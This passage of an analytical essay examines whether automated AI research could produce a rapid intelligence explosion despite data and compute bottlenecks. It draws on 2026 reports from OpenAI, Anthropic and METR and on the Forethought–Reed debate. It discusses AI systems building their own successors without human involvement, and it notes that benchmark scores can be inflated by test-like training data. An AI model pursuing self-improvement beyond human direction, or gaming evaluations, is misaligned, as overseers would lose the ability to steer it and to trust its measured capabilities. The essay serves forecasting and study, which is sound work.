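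The argument is most plausible for data that people have collected but not fully used. The characters learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. Einstein did something similar with measurements of weight and inertia that physicists had known about for years. Nobody knows how many more such discoveries could be made from the existing scientific record, but a fast reader is well suited to finding them.

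### What faster thinking saves on a research project

The formula for learning time shows how these limits interact. Suppose a project needs 10,000 experiments that last one day each. The laboratory can run 100 at once. The work takes 20 rounds, because later experiments depend on earlier results, and the scientists spend ten days thinking in each round. The total is

T = r·c + e·max(n/p, r) = 20 × 10 + 1 × max(10,000/100, 20) = 300 days

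Thinking takes 200 of these days and experiments take 100. The table shows what various changes would save.

| Project | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 200 days | 100 days | 300 days |
| A tenth of the experiments | 200 days | 20 days | 220 days |
| Thinking 30 times faster | 6.7 days | 100 days | 106.7 days |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 0.2 days | 100 days | 100.2 days |
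| Thinking 1,000 times faster, with a tenth of the experiments | 0.2 days | 20 days | 20.2 days |
| The same, with room for 1,000 experiments at once | 0.2 days | 20 days | 20.2 days |
| The same, but with 100 at once and half as many rounds | 0.1 days | 10 days | 10.1 days |
| The same, but with 20 rounds and one-hour experiments | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |

Today's models write about 30 times faster than people speak, and thinking 30 times faster already gives most of the benefit. Going from 30 to 1,000 times faster saves less than a week. At that point the laboratory limits the speed of learning, and better sample efficiency saves 80 days. Running 500 experiments at once would save the same 80 days without better sample efficiency, so a company with enough money could choose either.

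With a tenth of the experiments, the laboratory could finish in ten days if it knew in advance which ones to run. It takes 20 because there are 20 rounds and each takes a day to produce results. A machine that thought ten million times faster than the scientists would still need 20 days, so only fewer rounds or shorter experiments would save much more time.

A fast thinker could try to reduce the number of rounds by thinking more in each one. This is the realistic version of Yudkowsky's idea that thinking can replace observation. At 1,000 times human speed, a day of thought equals nearly three years of a scientist's. If a day of thought in every round cut the number of rounds from 20 to 10, the project would take ten days of thinking and ten of experiments. The total would still be 20 days, so the extra thinking would save almost no time.

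Thinking longer to reduce the number of experiments would save much more time if experiments were slow. If each round of experiments took a year, 20 rounds would take 20 years. If thinking longer halved the number of rounds, the machine could think for up to a year per round without taking longer overall. A scientist would need 1,000 years to do as much thinking as the machine does in that year.

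## AI systems doing AI research

AI research looks like a field where a fast thinker would spend very little time waiting for experiments, because they run on computers. The research could also produce AI systems that learn from less data. Claims that AI capability will rise very fast therefore depend mostly on AI systems taking over this work. In a software intelligence explosion, these systems would improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware.

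### How a model learns a profession

For now, adding a professional skill to a model takes a lot of human help. To teach a model to prepare the documents for a company merger, for example, a developer would typically go through these steps:

1. Lawyers write good examples and explain their reasoning, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate them.
2. Lawyers and engineers build practice environments, which are software versions of the working situation. A program, or another model with the lawyers' marking guide, scores each attempt.
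3. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts.
4. Engineers look for tasks where the model still fails, and build more environments for those.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains that practice works only if the model already has some chance of getting a task right. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts produce about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million, 999 out of 1,000 batches of that size contain no successes. The experts' examples raise the success rate enough for practice to begin.

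A pass-or-fail score gives a model at most 1 bit of information per attempt, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model passes 1 percent of the time, even though one attempt may run to thousands of tokens. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. The sparse feedback from pass-or-fail scores helps explain why models need so many more attempts than students do.

The expert work is very specific. Patel mentions job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for consultants to write template market research. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) cites the start-up Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. At that rate, 1,000 engineers could build about 50,000 environments a year. This is expensive but not slow, because the engineers can all work at once. The approach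 suits common tasks better than jobs where new problems keep coming up.

### Better data or better algorithms

Patel argues that models have improved mainly because of better data, and doubts that their sample efficiency in training has changed much in recent years. One piece of evidence is that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can train on a leading model's answers but can't see how its developer trained it, so Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if training methods mattered most.

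However, a model's answers also reflect any better methods its developer used, so competitors can benefit from those methods by training on the answers, without knowing how the methods work. The short lag therefore shows that capability is easy to copy through data, but not that data produced it in the first place.

Measurements of algorithmic progress don't settle the question either. Researchers usually measure how much less computation a new model needs to match an old one, but the new model has normally trained on better data too. Reed cites analyses by Anson Ho and Beren Millidge that credit data with much of the improvement. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is much more optimistic about automated research than Reed is, but also calls it quite plausible that a large fraction of the gains came from data. Separating the effects of data and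 model design would require training old and new designs on both old and new data.

According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI companies pay up to millions of dollars for training questions that look almost identical to those in popular tests. Scores on these tests can then rise quickly without the models improving as much at other tasks.

The experiments with a fixed text showed that researchers can improve data efficiency through better algorithms, though this took a lot of computing. If most past progress came from better algorithms, automated researchers could continue it inside a data centre. If it came mostly from experts' examples, automated researchers would need another source of good data once they were better than the experts.

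### How much AI research AI does now

In August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

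Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks to do with running models. OpenAI's use of coding agents is also doubling roughly every month, measured by what the usage would cost at its public prices (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

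Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still required as much of that work, even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers have changed how they work, perhaps by testing many more ideas in code. Those extra ideas may be less valuable than the ones they would have tested anyway.

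Some tests compare AI with human researchers directly. Anthropic ran two of those in the table. Clark's *Automating AI Research* describes PostTrainBench, in which agents fine-tune small models to raise the models' test scores. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

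| Task | AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up code that trains a small model (Anthropic) | 52 times faster | 4 times faster after four to eight hours |
| Use a weak model to supervise a stronger one (Anthropic) | 97% of the possible gain, after 800 hours of agents' work | 23%, after about a week's work by two researchers |
| Fine-tune small models (Clark) | Score of 25 to 28% | Score of 51% |
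| Invent a training method (Owen and Bye) | At most 15% of the human method's gain | 100%, by definition |

The agents did best when people had chosen the problem and supplied a score to improve. Clark thinks this may be enough, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He gives a better than 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Owen and Bye's result suggests that invention is harder than this kind of engineering, but it covers only one method.

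Anthropic also tested research judgement by asking models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. This shows that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly.

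The best attempt to measure the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

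The estimated doubling in how fast Anthropic improves its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

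### Forethought's argument

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that current models need far too much data to learn every job in the economy. Its answer is that they only need to learn AI research first. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems reach the point where a company would make about as much research progress using only AI as it would using only people.
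2. They improve AI software faster and faster. This doesn't need ever more data, because better software means getting the same capability from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.
3. They find a way of learning that is at least as sample-efficient as a person's. It might be a new training method, better learning in context, better use of synthetic data or a completely new approach.
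4. The new method also works on tasks outside the data centre.
5. AI companies collect real-world data, and AI learns to do most work in competitive industries within about a year.

Forethought estimates that 1,000 people per job could supply the data by recording their screens and wearing cameras. In four months they would record 333 years of work, or more than eight 40-year careers.

Whether that is enough depends on step 3, which affects how much experience the learner needs. Suppose a person takes five years to master a job. A learner that needs 1,000 times as much experience would need 5,000 years of recordings, which 15,000 people could produce in four months. A learner that needs 100,000 times as much would need recordings of 1.5 million people over the same four months for each job. Four months of recordings also can't show how a decision turned out if the result takes years to appear.

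Forethought argues for step 4 by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can train a network to play either one. Researchers developed the transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robots. People can learn mathematics with brains that evolved before mathematics existed. Automated researchers could develop methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones, such as accounting software or an online game, and keep only those that transfer. They could also check the methods on a few real-world tasks.

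Forethought concedes that a lack of data could delay the start of the explosion. Companies have plenty of examples of code, but few that show how a good researcher decides what to try. If practice on one research task doesn't help much with others, companies may have to build training environments for most of them.

Forethought expects two slowdowns after the start. One is a "paradigm tax" on new techniques. Models understand transformers well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. A technique that AI has just invented will have no such material, so models may be worse at using it than at using the techniques in their training data. They could write their own tutorials, but current models need many varied examples to learn something thoroughly. Learning in context takes far fewer examples, which should reduce the disadvantage for techniques that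 can be explained in a few pages.

The other slowdown comes from what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Companies have improved their data partly by hiring better experts. Once AI is better than any expert, it has to produce the better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each one. Reinforcement learning already does this in some fields, but it takes more computation than imitating people.

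Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It also argues that progress would still accelerate, because the problems would slow every advance by roughly the same factor. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. But if the slowdown factor doubled with each advance, from 1 to 2 to 4, all three would take 12 months. Nobody has measured how the factor changes, so the assumption that it stays roughly the same is a reasonable guess.

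### Reed's argument

Reed had argued four months earlier that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. Models get good at what they can practise, and for most tasks AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The internet contains a lot of writing about how to run a company or negotiate a treaty, but almost no step-by-step records of people doing it. Training on this text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing a game. Programming is an exception because the code people put online is the work itself.

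Reed asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are now where programming would be without the internet, though he admits this is partly a guess.

Reed thinks sample efficiency can't make up for missing data, because a learner that needs a thousand times less data still learns nothing if it has none. He also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. A simulator can't reproduce what customers want if nobody knows that until they choose, and an isolated AI system may be unable to tell whether it is really improving. Reed points out that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a popular programming test. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle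 that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

Sample efficiency reduces how much deployment a learner needs, though Reed is right that it doesn't create data. In one of his examples, he spends weeks planning his strategy for the board game Twilight Imperium, and the plan fails within minutes of the game starting. Planning can't replace that first game. But each game takes about 12 hours, so a player who needs ten games to become good needs 120 hours, while one who needs a million games needs more than 1,000 years.

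Forethought and Reed therefore agree that AI has to learn real jobs from real data. They disagree about whether automated researchers can develop a sample-efficient learning method before they have that data. Forethought expects success on varied digital tasks to be a good guide to success elsewhere. Reed doubts that anyone could tell a good method from a bad one without testing them on a wide range of real problems.

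The transformer is weaker evidence for Forethought's view than it looks. It can learn in many fields, but not from little data, so developers still had to collect a large dataset for each one, including hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings for robots. People are a better example, because they learn unfamiliar subjects from little data. But evolution tested their brains in the physical world, and Reed could say that this is why they work so well there.

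Anthropic's experiment on supervising a stronger model supports Reed. The agents found methods that recovered 97 percent of the possible gain in the test, but these didn't transfer cleanly to the large models in Anthropic's products. If results can fail to carry over from one digital setting to another, they may also fail to carry over to a hospital or a factory. But Anthropic found the problem by trying the methods on larger models, the kind of check Forethought proposes.

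AI companies already have customers in many industries, so they aren't isolated in the way Reed's data centre is. But many companies refuse to share their data because what they know gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay for the data or train a separate model for each customer, though learning would be slower than if companies pooled their data. Reed agrees that deployment can supply what is missing, but expects it to be long and expensive.

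### Computing for experiments

A shortage of computing power could hold back automated research even if data doesn't. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company that adds researchers doesn't automatically get more chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to work out how much this matters.

A model's capability depends on the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose they used to contribute equally. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally in improving software:

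software progress = constant · √(L·K)

where L is research labour and K is computing for experiments. With K on its old path, three times the software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9, which rises to about 10 because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

So a tenfold increase in labour may have produced only a twofold increase in the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speedup at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey at Anthropic was weak evidence, partly because people find such speedups hard to judge.

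By the same formula, progress at four times the old pace would take 49 times the original labour, and ten times the old pace would take 361 times, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Companies can add labour by running more copies of a model, but the copies use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

Forecasters often use a number called r to express the conditions for a software explosion. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and slows down if r is below 1. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1 and rely on rough measures such as the number of published papers.

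Those estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. In a purely software explosion, the computing power available for experiments would stay about the same. If that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, which is roughly its share of AI companies' research spending, holding it constant divides r by three. An r of 1.5 would drop to 0.5, and progress would slow down rather than accelerate.

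Forethought accepts the related problem that some improvements work better in larger training runs, and that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if the runs stopped growing. That would halve r, which Forethought says "could very plausibly block" the explosion. Forethought treats this as a shortage of computing, not of data, so its paper's title is compatible with there being no explosion.

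Some evidence suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and their use of computing for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing, so researchers evidently had other uses for it. OpenAI expects that computing may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion.

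Early research on sample efficiency may be slowed less than other work, because it can use small datasets. The Slowrun record from April took 2,176 H100-hours, so a company with 100,000 H100s could run about 1,100 experiments of that size a day. It would still have to confirm that the best methods work in large models. If each confirmation takes a 90-day training run and depends on the one before, the company can do only four a year.

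### Three conclusions from the same gap

Researchers disagree about how much computing a sample-efficient learner would need. Byrnes expects that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as capable and fast as a person could run, and even learn from scratch, on something like one consumer gaming chip. He thinks the brain uses a kind of learning algorithm that researchers haven't discovered. He bases his hardware estimate mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only slightly on sample efficiency.

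Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that current methods lack something fundamental. But Bouchard takes this as evidence that AGI is far off, because nobody knows how to close the gap. The two views are compatible, as Byrnes has pointed out, because an algorithm could take decades to find and then run on cheap hardware.

*Dissolving* attributes most of the gap in sample efficiency between humans and machines to unfair comparisons, small models and a lack of economic pressure to save data. It predicts that developers will close much of the rest with known methods, such as world models and synthetic data. Because those methods mostly save data by using more computing power, the author doubts that training an AGI could take less than about 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer chip, but sees no reason to think that AGI is far away.

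The gap alone isn't enough to establish which of these views is right. The brain shows that sample-efficient learning is possible with a brain's resources, but not how long researchers would take to discover the method, or whether it would need little computing on a chip. So far, the fixed-text experiments best fit the *Dissolving* essay, since their data savings took a lot of extra computing, but they have closed only a small part of the gap with people.

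A software explosion would be much easier if Byrnes is right about the hardware. A company with 100,000 chips could train tens of thousands of complete candidates at once, and computing power would hardly limit its experiments. If the essay is right, the same company could test perhaps a hundred at a time. Chips would matter less if Bouchard is right, because more experiments don't help much if nobody knows what to try.

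The *Dissolving* essay also argues that AI could transform work without learning as efficiently as people do. Even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, a company could train a model once and run many copies for less than the wages of the workers they replaced. People would keep an advantage in work that changes faster than developers can collect data and retrain the model, unless the model could learn the changes in context.
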